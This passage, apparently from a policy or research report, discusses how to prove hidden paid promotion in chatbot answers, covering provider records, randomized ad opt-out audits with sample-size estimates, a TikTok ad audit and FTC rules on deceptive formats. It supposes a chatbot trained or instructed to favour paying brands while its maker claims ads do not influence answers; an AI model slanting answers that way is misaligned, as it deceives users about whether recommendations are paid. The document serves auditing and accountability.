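Identical words can be paid or unpaid, so proof of payment has to come from outside the text, most directly from the provider's records. In the interview *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, an OpenAI advertising executive says that advertisers bring the budgets and "we control the decisioning", meaning the choice of ad for each conversation. OpenAI should therefore be able to tell which ad it matched with which chat, but advertisers can't, because OpenAI gives them only totals, such as views and clicks.

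ChatGPT has an ads history page where users can see which brands' ads they have been shown and when. The page covers only what OpenAI treats as ads, so it would not reveal a promotion that the company was hiding.

Records useful for investigating hidden promotion would include the instructions the model received and details of any training meant to make it favour a product. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users can't check for such subtle changes without access to the training data or fine-tuning process. That is right if checking means proving what caused a particular answer. But an independent auditor could have this access without the data becoming public, and outsiders can still run experiments on the finished chatbot.

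Provider records also miss payments that go to someone other than the provider. Social media has had this problem for years, because brands can pay video creators without involving the platform. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok, used a small AI model to look at three frames from each video and sort the ads into formal, disclosed and undisclosed ones. The researchers describe undisclosed promotion as especially hard to detect. Even when the model correctly identified a video's commercial purpose, it relied on the content and had no record of payment.

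A legal duty to disclose payment puts the burden on the companies that know about the payment. An employee's testimony or a contract could then prove a violation, without argument over whether the wording sounds like an ad. The duty wouldn't make a hidden ad easier to spot in the text, and a company determined to conceal one could ignore the duty.

The other approach is to compare answers with and without an advertiser's involvement. OpenAI makes one such comparison possible by letting users on the Free tier opt out of ads in exchange for fewer messages a day. An auditor could open many Free accounts, opt a random half of them out of ads, and ask the same shopping questions from every account.

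Suppose a brand appears in 20% of answers to accounts without ads and 30% of answers to accounts with ads. About 290 answers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the rates were 20% and 22%, it would take about 6,500 per group. Both figures assume independent answers. Even the larger test would need far fewer answers than the 127,000 conversations in the audit by Friedler and colleagues.

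This test would miss any promotion shown to all users regardless of their ad settings. A cooperating advertiser could help detect such promotion by turning its ad spending on and off in randomly chosen weeks. Even if the chatbot's answers changed with the spending, that would not prove that anyone had sold a place in them, because a campaign might also lead to news articles and reviews that the chatbot finds and repeats.

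*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) proposes a standard procedure for measuring which brands a chatbot recommends by asking it the same question repeatedly, and studies how many repetitions are enough. Żatuchin runs a company that sells a product based on the method. Such a procedure can show how often a brand appears, but testing whether payment affects the result requires varying the payment.

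### The question US law asks

Under the FTC's 2015 policy statement on deceptively formatted advertisements, whether an ad is deceptive depends on the overall impression it gives reasonable consumers, so proof of payment doesn't settle the question. An ad is deceptive if its format is likely to mislead consumers about whether it is advertising, and if knowing the truth would probably affect their choices. Misleading a significant minority of consumers can be enough.

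A detector's score doesn't measure whether readers recognize an ad. An ad that the detector misses may be obvious to readers, and one that scores 0.99 may still mislead half of them, since they never see the score. In both cases, the legal question is about the ad's effect on readers.

Better evidence would come from showing the answer to people like the chatbot's users and asking what they took the recommendation to be. A control group would see the answer without the ad. The user studies described earlier are a start, but most tested chatbots that researchers had built. Results for a real product would also depend on its layout and how visible its labels are. A label doesn't automatically make an ad lawful if many people overlook it, as about half did in the experiment by Tang and colleagues.

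A company's assurances to its users also matter. Someone who has read under every ad that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers has good reason to believe that the recommendations in those answers are unpaid. If OpenAI ever did sell a place in an answer, that assurance would make the ad more misleading than the same words from a chatbot whose maker had made no such promise.
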